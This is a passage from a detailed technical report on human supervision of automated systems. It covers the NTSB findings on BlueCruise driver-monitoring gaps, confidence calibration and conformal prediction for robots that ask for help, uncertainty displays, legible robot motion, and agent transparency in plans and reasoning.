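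In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout and gave no further alert. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

It isn't known whether he also received a forward collision warning. He remembered no alerts, and the module that would have recorded a collision warning saved no data from the crash.

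In Philadelphia, the car gave one audible alert, 26 seconds before impact. Three seconds later, it recorded that the driver's eyes were on the road. For the last 5 seconds before impact, it classified her as attentive with high confidence. A still image from 2 seconds before the crash shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a dark, phone-shaped object in her left hand. The software requested a forward collision warning less than 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even if it reached her.

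Investigators later tested the monitoring system in a stationary Mach-E. A man about as tall as the driver sat in the same position and held a phone near the top of the steering wheel, where the camera couldn't see most of it. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. Without a phone, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the top of the wheel rather than the road. The test shows that the driver could have used a phone there without an alert, but it doesn't prove that she did, and investigators never obtained her phone.

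### How a brief glance reset the timer

Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds restarted the 5-second count. A driver could therefore alternate between looking away for 4 seconds and looking back for 0.3 seconds for the whole journey without getting an alert, despite looking away 93% of the time. At 108 km/h, the car would travel 120 metres during each look away.

Now suppose the system alerts the driver after a total of 10 seconds of looking away within any 30 seconds. Two full cycles take 8.6 seconds and include 8 seconds of looking away. Another 2 seconds away brings the total to 10, so the alert comes after 10.6 seconds.

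A 3-second limit on each look would catch this driver too. It would not have alerted the San Antonio driver in his last 5 seconds, when none of his looks at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds. If he had kept repeating that pattern, he would have reached the 10-second total after 12.4 seconds. It is unclear whether the 10-second rule would have prompted him in time, because nobody knows where he was looking between the two alerts.

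Such brief looks at the road aren't enough, because people often miss hazards that are rare. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people needed less than half a second of video to detect a sudden hazard, but half the clips contained one. In another study, only 1% of clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night is closer to the second case.

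### From the first prompt to a controlled stop

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses stricter criteria in its October 2025 protocol (as summarized by the NTSB) than Ford did in 2022. Cars must meet these criteria to get a top rating, but the law doesn't require them.

| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Single look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
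| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must detect |

Drivers could still work around the stricter rule. If a 2-second look at the road clears the count, a driver who alternates 2.9 seconds away with 2 seconds back gets no alert and looks away 59% of the time. That is far better than 93%, and 2 seconds gives the driver a reasonable chance of noticing a stationary car.

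The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American body, also rates these systems. Its 2024 protocol examines how accurately the car tracks a driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a driver can defeat the hands-on check by hanging a weight on the wheel. Unlike IIHS, Euro NCAP also tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, so a good relative rating doesn't rule out the flaws in these crashes.

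UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, sets approval rules for assisted driving in countries that apply it. It requires a car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, prompt a driver who isn't, and make the prompts stronger if there is no response. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. The European Union separately requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026, including when people drive manually. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring.

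The timing of each stage affects how far a car travels with nobody supervising it. Suppose a driver becomes unresponsive at 108 km/h. The car shows a message after 3 seconds, adds a sound after 6 and vibration after 9, and starts slowing at 2 m/s² after 12. It covers 360 metres before it begins to slow and another 225 before it stops, for a total of 585. If it starts slowing when the sound begins, the total falls to 405 metres, and the deceleration also prompts the driver to respond. However, drivers who had looked away only briefly would find the early slowing annoying, and following traffic would have to slow too.

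The final stop is also dangerous, because a car that halts in a motorway lane after its driver has passed out becomes the same kind of obstacle as the Honda in San Antonio. The car should turn on its hazard lights, call for help and move to the hard shoulder if it can do so safely.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB recommended that Ford change driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that the system counts repeated short distractions, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and times its alerts to keep glances away from the road short. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and to restrict how far above the speed limit drivers can set the speed-limit-based cruise control. At the time of the crashes, drivers could set it up to 20 mph above the limit.

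It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. It also said these cars should record driver alerts and system faults, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum about two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from investigators after a month. It recommended that the Department of Transportation write guidelines for the design of partial automation, including maximum speeds.

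The NTSB also repeated its request for all new cars to have technology that detects drunk drivers. Ford's monitoring camera could detect only distraction. A separate feature checked for drowsiness based on how the driver steered, so it worked only during manual steering.

When NTSB (2026) announced the findings on 31 March, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called for stronger safety standards and better oversight. The agency can't enforce its recommendations. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never responded. NHTSA continued its research and presented some initial results in November 2025.

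Ford replied that it would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That finding is compatible with the criticism, because the reset rule worked as Ford had designed it. Jacobs reports that Ford has also called BlueCruise safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". But whether they do depends partly on the system.

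Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that BlueCruise drivers reached one billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, counting from 2021. Ford also recently enabled hands-free towing on its 2027 F-150 pickup. The mileage shows how widely people use the system, but not how often drivers using it crash or whether Ford has changed the reset rule.

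### Do attention warnings keep drivers attentive?

In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers still hit an object in their path while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. These drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the object. A gaze-monitoring system would have classified them as attentive.

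Outside experiments, drivers often do only the minimum the system requires. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes, but the car detected force on the wheel for a total of only 25 seconds. In a more recent road study cited by the NTSB, drivers using a hands-required system got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 65 mph that is about 20 warnings an hour, often enough to become routine. The Philadelphia driver may have avoided alerts another way, since the NTSB concluded that she probably held her phone where it wouldn't set one off.

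Like NHTSA's list of Tesla crashes, these investigations can't show how often alerts succeed, but they do show that a single response to an alert is weak evidence that the driver is paying attention again. A system could count alerts over the whole trip and respond more strongly when they repeat. The San Antonio driver got two within 21 seconds. Switching off the automation at the second alert would have left a distracted man to steer at 75 mph, so the car would have to slow down first.

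Another approach is to have the driver share the steering with the system. The NTSB cites research in which such systems kept the car less precisely centred but kept drivers more engaged. Drivers could feel the imperfect steering, which discouraged overreliance. This works only with hands on the wheel, so a carmaker would have to give up some of the comfort that attracts buyers to hands-free driving.

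## Communicating uncertainty

A driver can know which mode is active without knowing how well the automation is performing, because the mode icon looks the same on a clear afternoon as in thickening fog. Messages about uncertainty are meant to provide this missing information.

### Three things a machine can be unsure about

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave". The robot may be unsure whether the object on the counter is a bowl, whether the bowl will slip from its gripper, or which of two bowls the person means.

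The remedy depends on what the robot is unsure about. If it is unsure what it is sensing, it can move its camera closer. If it is unsure what will happen, it can move more slowly or leave the job to a person. If it is unsure what the person wants, it has to ask, because no sensor can detect that. In the example, one of the bowls is metal, so a wrong guess about which bowl the person wants could start a fire.

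A robot may be unsure what it is seeing, whether its action will work, or what the operator wants. If it has a 90% chance of being right on each count, independently, its chance of doing the right thing successfully is only about 73%. But an operator who reads "73% confident" can't tell whether to wipe the camera, clear the counter or answer a question. If the robot asks "Which bowl?", the operator knows what it needs.

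### When 80% means 80%

A machine's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine turns out to be right. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition as

P(success | reported confidence = c) = c

A robot that reports 80% confidence on a set of trials should succeed on about 80% of them. To check this, engineers group trials with similar reported confidence and count the successes in each group. The figures below are invented.

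| Reported confidence | Trials | Successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 10 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of trials, is 8.75 points. The robot is overconfident at every level. Its overconfidence in the last row is probably the most harmful, because an operator who expects 10 failures in 200 trials gets 30.

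Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure useful. A robot that succeeds at 91% of its tasks could display "91%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would learn nothing about which tasks to watch. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) included a constant predictor of this kind in its tests of confidence estimates for a simulated robot arm. The constant predictor had a lower calibration error than the paper's own method (0.017 against 0.062), so a team comparing calibration error alone would have chosen it. But given one failed run and one successful run, it identified the failure only 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the paper's method did so 88% of the time. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is a better guide because it also reflects how well a method tells failures from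 successes. The paper's method had the better Brier score (0.068 against 0.094, where lower is better).

### Why a raw score isn't ready to display

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Some of these models choose each movement from a fixed list and assign every option a probability. That probability applies only to the next movement, so showing it to the operator would not indicate whether the task is likely to succeed. If a robot has knocked over the bottle it should be lifting, for example, the model can still assign a high probability to its next movement even though the task may no longer be possible.

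In simulated tasks, Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested four scores based on a model's output probabilities as failure detectors. On average, each distinguished a failed run from a successful one between 48% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models generate continuous movements and do not produce such probabilities.

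The usual repair is Platt scaling. Engineers run the robot on a set of trials, record each raw score s and whether the task succeeded, and fit a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

The data determine α and β. If α were 8 and β were −5.6, a raw score of 0.9 would become 83% and 0.7 would become 50%. This changes the displayed figure but not the robot's movements. Zollo and Zemel reduced calibration error by almost another 20% in some cases by fitting a separate curve for each dimension of movement, such as wrist rotation or the gripper. Averaging the scores over 20 rewordings of the same instruction also reduced the error, by up to about 40% for one model.

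All their tests used simulated tasks that engineers had specially trained the models to do, so real robots may do worse. In 151 runs on a real arm, Huang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.05 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.16 for folding a towel, a task the arm completed only half the time. The displayed confidence may therefore be least accurate on tasks the robot often fails, where the operator needs it most.

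### Number, bar, word, alarm or light

| Form | Example | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "Grip 80% likely to hold" | A technician comparing many runs | Looks more precise than it is |
| Graded bar | Five bars out of seven | A quick check on a changing level | The operator has to keep looking |
| A few verbal levels | "Sure", "Unsure", "Can't tell" | The general public | People interpret the same word differently |
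| Graded alarm | Amber for "possible", red for "probable" | Rare hazards and busy operators | Operators may ignore the lower level |
| Peripheral light or vibration | A light strip that changes colour | An operator who is looking elsewhere | Gives a level but no reason |

The amount of test data limits how finely a display can divide the scale. If a figure of 80% comes from 100 trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so the data can't reliably distinguish 79% from 83%. Often the data can support only three or four levels. It also helps to tie each level to something the operator should do, such as "Unsure. Watch the gripper".

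Unlike a number or a bar, a graded alarm stays quiet most of the time. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one with people who were doing a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that automated monitoring can improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alarms can help people divide their attention and don't necessarily increase the demands on it.

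To see what a second alarm level can and can't do, suppose the pallet truck with fading brakes uses the lowest and highest of the three earlier thresholds. It gives an amber alarm between the two and a red alarm above the higher one.

| Level | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Amber | 17 | 2,250 | under 1% |

The supervisor can now take red alarms seriously. But fewer than 1 in 100 amber alarms is true, and a supervisor who learns to ignore them is back to catching 81 of the 100 hazards. The amber level therefore helps only if the supervisor acts on it or the truck slows down automatically.

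### What drivers did with uncertainty displays

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a schematic face with an uncertain expression when the automation was in an unclear situation. When the automation failed, drivers who had this symbol kept a longer time to collision, and they trusted the automation more. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars on the instrument panel to show how certain the automation was. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over control faster.

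*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) also measured the drawbacks of communicating uncertainty. For 20 minutes, 34 participants did a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h). Fog cut visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 91. For one group, the instrument panel showed a beating heart and its rate, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The panel also flashed red for half a second at each increase. At the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

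| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach (minimum time to collision) | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s (not a reliable difference) |

The two groups reacted about equally fast, so the advantage probably came from what the drivers had seen before the request. In the last 40 seconds before it, drivers with the heartbeat spent 22 percentage points more time looking at the road than during the earlier clear stretch. The other group drove through the same fog, but their gaze and trust hardly changed.

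But the heartbeat group reported significantly more effort. They solved fewer search tasks even in clear air, and they complained about having to keep checking the display, which took up 12% of their looking time before the takeover request.

The experiment probably shows the display at its best. The displayed heart rate followed the visibility exactly, whereas a real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty and would sometimes be wrong. All participants met the fog in the same order, with the worst near the end. Because the heartbeat always came with the red flash, it's unclear which of the two made people look up.

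More recently, in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025; a different Kunze) tested a single early alert. In their online study, 60 people experienced simulated takeovers with and without the alert before the takeover request. With the alert, people felt they had more notice and were better prepared, and they better understood why they needed to take over. The alert also weakened the influence of fatigue, stress and trust. It made switching away from another task only modestly easier, and heavily distracted people still found that hard. These results are mostly ratings by people who weren't in a car, so they can't show that the alert would prevent a crash.

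### Do operators use these displays or ignore them?

The simulator studies suggest that drivers rely on the car more appropriately when it displays its uncertainty. The opposing view is that they would soon stop looking at the display outside a short experiment. Kunze (2017) pointed out that drivers may miss a change on an instrument-panel display because it needs regular glances. Large and colleagues (2017), whom Kunze and colleagues cite, found that people who monitored such displays for a long time did miss changes. Kunze and colleagues also doubt that drivers would keep checking the display in a car that nearly always performs safely.

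Both sides could be right about different displays. Much seems to depend on whether a change attracts the driver's attention, as the red flash did, or is noticed only if the driver looks. A display that people have to check also takes attention away from whatever else they are doing.

The display's track record also matters. If a car reports high uncertainty 30 times a month and needs help once, 97% of those reports lead to no need for help, which is the false alarm problem again. The operator also needs something useful to do when the reported uncertainty changes, even if it is only to put down the phone. A driver who can't tell what the car is unsure about has little idea what to look for.

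This evidence suggests that announcing changes in uncertainty is better than displaying its level continuously, at least for drivers with something else to do. Announcements would keep most of what helped in the heartbeat study and avoid much of the constant checking. Results from a 20-minute drive don't show how people will behave after six months. A continuous display may still suit a technician or remote supervisor whose job is to watch it.

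No display based on confidence scores can warn the operator about an object that the software misses, because that object has no score. The display could show a calm 50 beats a minute just before a crash.

### How a robot can ask only when it is unsure

Robots can also use uncertainty to decide when to interrupt someone. Ren and colleagues built KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. The model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. Because the raw scores aren't calibrated, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set the cut-off for a high enough score.

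Suppose the designer has 19 past cases and wants the robot's shortlist to omit the right option at most 10% of the time.

1. For each case, a person records the right option.
2. The software calculates a nonconformity score for each case, which is 1 minus the model's score for the right option. A high value means that the model rated the right option poorly.
3. It sorts the 19 values and takes the 18th smallest as the cut-off, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose this is 0.70.
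4. In a new situation, it keeps every option with a nonconformity score of 0.70 or less, which means a model score of at least 0.30.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the person to choose. KnowNo also asks if none remains.

If the model gives "plastic bowl" 0.52, "metal bowl" 0.36 and every other option less than 0.30, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If "plastic bowl" gets 0.81, the robot goes ahead without asking.

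If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 past cases, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It falls in the first 18 places 18 times out of 20, so a cutoff at the 18th value keeps the right option at least 90% of the time. A 10% error target needs at least 9 past cases, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

The argument does not depend on the model being good. A poor model raises the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of help requests rose from 67% to 86%.

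Their two main tests on real robots used deliberately ambiguous instructions or preferences that the robot knew only in part.

| Task | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Completed without any help | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 92% of trials |
| Kitchen errands | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

A simpler method with the same planning success asked for help in 100% and 81% of trials. KnowNo is an improvement, but a robot that asks in 92% of trials still needs someone nearby almost all the time.

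### What the guarantee leaves out

The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the arm can still fail to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has a correct description of the scene and that the person answers correctly.

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of past cases. With only 19 cases per set, about one set in ten would give a true rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, so the target would hold for 99% of such sets. Labelling the cases took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

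The 90% figure is also an average over situations, so it doesn't mean the robot is right 90% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose the robot acts alone in 20% of situations and asks in the rest. If the 10% of situations where the right option is missing all fall in that 20%, the robot is wrong half the time when nobody is checking. A team should measure the error rate for acting alone separately.

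The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Say the team collects its cases in an office kitchen and then sends the robot to a hospital kitchen with unfamiliar containers. If the model gives the right options lower scores there, the old cut-off might keep them only 70% of the time, while the software still reports 90%. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of when robots should ask for help, treats the guarantee as formally valid only when the training, calibration and test data come from the same source, and tests separately with moved and unfamiliar objects. The team can check the guarantee by labelling a sample from the new site. If the right option is missing in 12 of 50 cases, where the target allows about 5, the team needs to calibrate again.

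### Predicting failure while the robot works

KnowNo handles uncertainty about which step to take, but a robot with a clear instruction can still drop the cup. Several newer systems address both problems. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that distinguishes uncertainty caused by ambiguous instructions from uncertainty caused by difficult tasks. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can proceed, ask a question in words, or request help with the movement itself, depending on the source of the uncertainty. Help with the movement is useful because a clearer instruction won't fix a gripper that keeps slipping.

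Other researchers try to detect a failure as it develops. The detector in *SAFE* computes a failure score from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, which look different when a task is going wrong. It flags a failure when the score exceeds a limit. The limit varies over the course of the task, because a score that is normal at the start may be a sign of trouble later. Conformal prediction sets the limit so that at most a chosen share of successful runs, say 10%, trigger a false alarm.

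That guarantee doesn't cover misses, so a detector that never raised a flag would satisfy it. On simulated tasks that the detector hadn't trained on, the better version of SAFE told a failed run from a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. Robots need the most help on unfamiliar tasks because, according to Gu and colleagues, these models succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones. Engineers also set the false alarm limit using familiar tasks, so it may not hold on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust to new scenes and wording by changing the data that engineers use to train them and set the limit.

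A correct flag can still come too late. *FailureSpot* (2026) therefore scores each moment of a run and compares when the flag was raised with when the failure began. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) proposes a measure that combines accuracy with earliness. *VLA-FAIL* also looks for unfamiliar internal signals and for successive plans that contradict each other, so it needs no examples of failure.

Help at the right moment can raise a robot's success rate. In a simulated test by Huang and colleagues, a robot completed 88.7% of its tasks alone, and 94.7% when an expert policy briefly took over in the riskiest 10% of runs. Taking over in 9% of runs chosen at random gave 89.7%. But the researchers picked the riskiest runs after seeing each one in full, which a working robot can't do. More help wasn't always better. With help in 30% of runs, success fell to 92.0%, while taking over at a fixed time in 27% of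 runs gave 94.0%.

An operator would also like to know what is going wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether software can name the type of failure. On a real robot doing familiar tasks, three versions of the software were right 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On unfamiliar tasks they did no better than guessing, at 13% to 22%. For now, a robot on a new task should probably say "I may fail at this" and show the camera view, since a confident but wrong diagnosis could send the operator to the wrong part of the machine.

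## Showing what the machine is about to do

A machine may be about to do the wrong thing even when its confidence level is high. The operator can prevent the mistake only if they learn of the action before it starts or very soon afterwards.

Suppose a partially automated car is waiting at a red light, 8 metres from the lane of crossing traffic. It wrongly detects a green light and sets off at 2 m/s². If the driver takes 3 seconds to respond to the movement and then brakes at 6 m/s², as in earlier examples, the car travels 9 metres before the brakes come on and stops after a total of 12 metres. If the car had announced "Light is green. Going" 2 seconds before it moved, and the driver had taken the same 3 seconds to respond to the announcement, the car would have stopped after 1.3 metres.

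The driver can check the first half of that message by looking through the windscreen. But a car that waits 2 seconds after every decision to go, to give this notice, will annoy its driver and everyone behind. One second of notice would be enough here, since the car would then stop after 5.3 metres.

### Five ways to show the next action

The lead times below are rough, and depend on how early the machine settles on a plan.

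| Form | Lead time | How the operator may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Path on a display | Several seconds, if the plan is ready | Takes the navigation route for the exact path, or misses a later change |
| Spoken announcement | The same, minus the time it takes to say | Applies "turn right" to the wrong street |
| Light projected on the ground | As far ahead as the light reaches | Can't tell whether the mark means "keep out" or "walk here" |
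| Indicator lamps | A few seconds | Expects a turn when the machine is only changing lanes |
| The movement itself | None, since the action has begun | Takes a swerve round a pothole for a lane change |

A display can be more specific than a lamp or a short phrase. If two side streets are a few metres apart, an indicator doesn't show which one the car will take. According to Autotypos' *Tesla FSD v15*, Tesla's new display marks the car's chosen street with arrows before the steering wheel starts to turn, but the driver has to look away from the road to see the arrows.

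Projected light puts the message where the machine will act, so it can inform both a worker beside the machine and other people in its way. In *That's on My Mind!* (2015), Chadalavada, Andreasson and colleagues fitted a projector to a robotic forklift and had it show its path and the floor space it was about to occupy. People who met the forklift responded to it better with this information. The distance the light reaches limits how much warning people get, so a truck moving at 1.5 metres a second with 3 metres of light in front of it gives them 2 seconds.

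Even simple lights can help people predict where a machine will move. *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (Szafir, Mutlu and Fong, 2015) tested four light signals on small drones. With three of them, people predicted the drone's direction faster and more accurately than with no signal. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) tested headset displays that showed a drone's intended movement to people sharing its workspace. With several of these displays, people worked more efficiently than when they could see only which way the drone was facing.

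Mazzola and colleagues favour bodily cues to reduce talk, but caution that people can misinterpret a robot's body if the designer is careless. People infer a robot's intentions from its movements even when nobody designed the movements to convey them, so roboticists have tried to work out which movements give the right impression.

### How an observer infers a goal from movement

Legible motion is movement chosen so that an observer can tell early what a robot is reaching for, such as which of two bowls that stand close together. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined it mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*.

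Suppose observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost C, which might reflect its length or how sharply it bends, and observers judge the path's probability to be proportional to e^(−C), so paths with a higher cost seem less likely. Let S be the starting point, Q the robot's present position, and V_G(X) the lowest possible cost of getting from any point X to a goal G.

1. If the robot is heading for G, its whole movement will cost at least C(S→Q) + V_G(Q), the cost so far plus the cheapest way to finish.
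2. The cheapest movement from the start would have cost V_G(S).
3. The more the first figure exceeds the second, the less the path looks like an attempt to reach G. The model gives the path so far a likelihood of about exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).
4. Bayes' rule multiplies this by P(G), the probability the observer gave to G beforehand, and scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

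The cost so far is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels, leaving

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

The exponent is the progress the robot has made towards G. If all goals are initially equally likely, the observer therefore favours the one the robot has made the most progress towards.

Say bowls A and B are equally likely and each is 5 cost units from the start. The arm moves to a point 3 units from A and 4 from B, so it has made 2 units of progress towards A and 1 towards B. The probability of A is

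e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

A gap of 2 units would make it 0.88, and a gap of 3 would make it 0.95. If A had been only 4 units away at the start, the same final position would be equal progress towards both bowls, and the observer's estimate would be back at 0.5. An arm's closeness to an object is weak evidence that the object is its goal if the arm started close to it.

The size of a cost unit represents how strongly people expect the robot to be efficient, and the designer has to estimate it from how people respond. If observers expect efficiency half as strongly as the model assumes, the 0.73 becomes 0.62.

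### Why the most legible path is often not the expected one

To score a whole movement, Dragan and colleagues average the probability of the true goal G* over time, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the duration of the movement. The weight falls steadily from T to zero because a correct guess at the last moment is of little use. The invented example below approximates this with four readings from a 4-second reach towards bowl A.

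| Time | Weight | Probability of A, direct reach | Probability of A, curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 s | 3 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2 s | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 s | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score | | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The curved reach swings out to the side away from B. A worker willing to act at 70% confidence can start after 1 second instead of 2.

Motion is predictable when it matches the path an observer expects from a robot whose goal they already know. The observer normally expects the most efficient path, so more efficient paths score higher for predictability. Legibility instead depends on the observer inferring the goal from the path. The direct reach is more predictable than the curve, which may look odd to somebody who already knew the robot was reaching for bowl A.

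Whether a robot arm should move directly or exaggerate its curve to show its goal depends on what the operator knows. On an assembly line where the arm always puts the part in the same bin, a worker gains nothing from an exaggerated curve and loses a little time. If the next bin depends on an order the worker hasn't seen, the worker can learn from the curve which bin it is. When the possible goals are far apart, a direct movement usually shows the goal and is also what the operator expects.

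### What people did with legible robots

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction between legible and predictable movement with several hundred people online. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a robot and a person, each heading for one of two goals, and stopped the video once they felt sure which goal it was. On the whole, they inferred the goal better from movements that scored as legible under the model. Participants also rated how well complete movements matched their expectations, and they rated the predictable ones higher. This supports the claim that the two properties can conflict, although watching a video for clues is easier than noticing a robot while doing something else.

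The score is flawed because it can keep rising as the movement becomes more exaggerated. In a second paper, *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the path could depart from the efficient one. In tests with people new to the robot, exaggeration within the limit made the robot's goal clearer. Exaggeration beyond the limit confused people and made them less confident about its goal.

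In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), a robot reached for a cup while the participant had to work out which one it was and collect the ingredients to go with it. Legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything could harm coordination, and participants thought less of the collaboration.

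These tasks had few possible goals, and the person had a reason to watch. In a crowded workspace, a path that curves away from one object may curve towards another, or towards the worker's elbow. A worker facing away from the arm can't see it move, so a robot that could hurt somebody still needs a sound or a vibration to warn them.

### Plans, reasons and expected outcomes

A remote supervisor often has more time than a worker at a bench, and may want to know why a machine has chosen a plan and how the plan will turn out. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, organizes this information into three levels, which follow Endsley's account of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting). An "agent" here is software that makes or recommends decisions. The delivery robot in the examples is invented.

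| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, present state, actions and plan | "Robot 12 will cross at Mill Street." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account | "The footbridge is closed." |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Arrives 14:20. Could be 10 minutes late if the crossing is busy." |

Each level gives the supervisor a different way to catch a mistake. A supervisor who knows about a parade on Mill Street needs only level 1 to decide to stop the robot. Level 2 helps one who knows that the footbridge reopened this morning, and level 3 helps one who knows that the customer leaves at 14:15.

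Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan as the best and another as a backup, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with only level 1 information in one block, levels 1 and 2 in another, and all three levels in the third. In three missions per block, the agent recommended the wrong plan as the best because it hadn't accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the agent's first choice would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time.

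Participants chose more accurately as they received more information. They didn't take reliably longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a heavier workload. This was unusual, since earlier studies had found that extra transparency required more time and effort from operators.

The result applies best to people who approve plans before anything moves. Every version included the plan, so the experiment measured the value of adding reasons and projections but not the value of the plan alone. The agent was also wrong far more often than most companies would accept in a working system, which gave participants good reason to read the details. A supervisor whose agent errs once in 500 plans might stop reading the details within a week. A driver at 108 km/h has no time for levels 2 and 3 during a manoeuvre, and would do better with level 1 and perhaps a word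 or two of explanation.

### The investigation of FSD's unexpected manoeuvres

American regulators are examining whether drivers using Tesla's FSD get even level 1 information in time. NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, separate from its investigation of FSD's visibility warnings. It opened the evaluation with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

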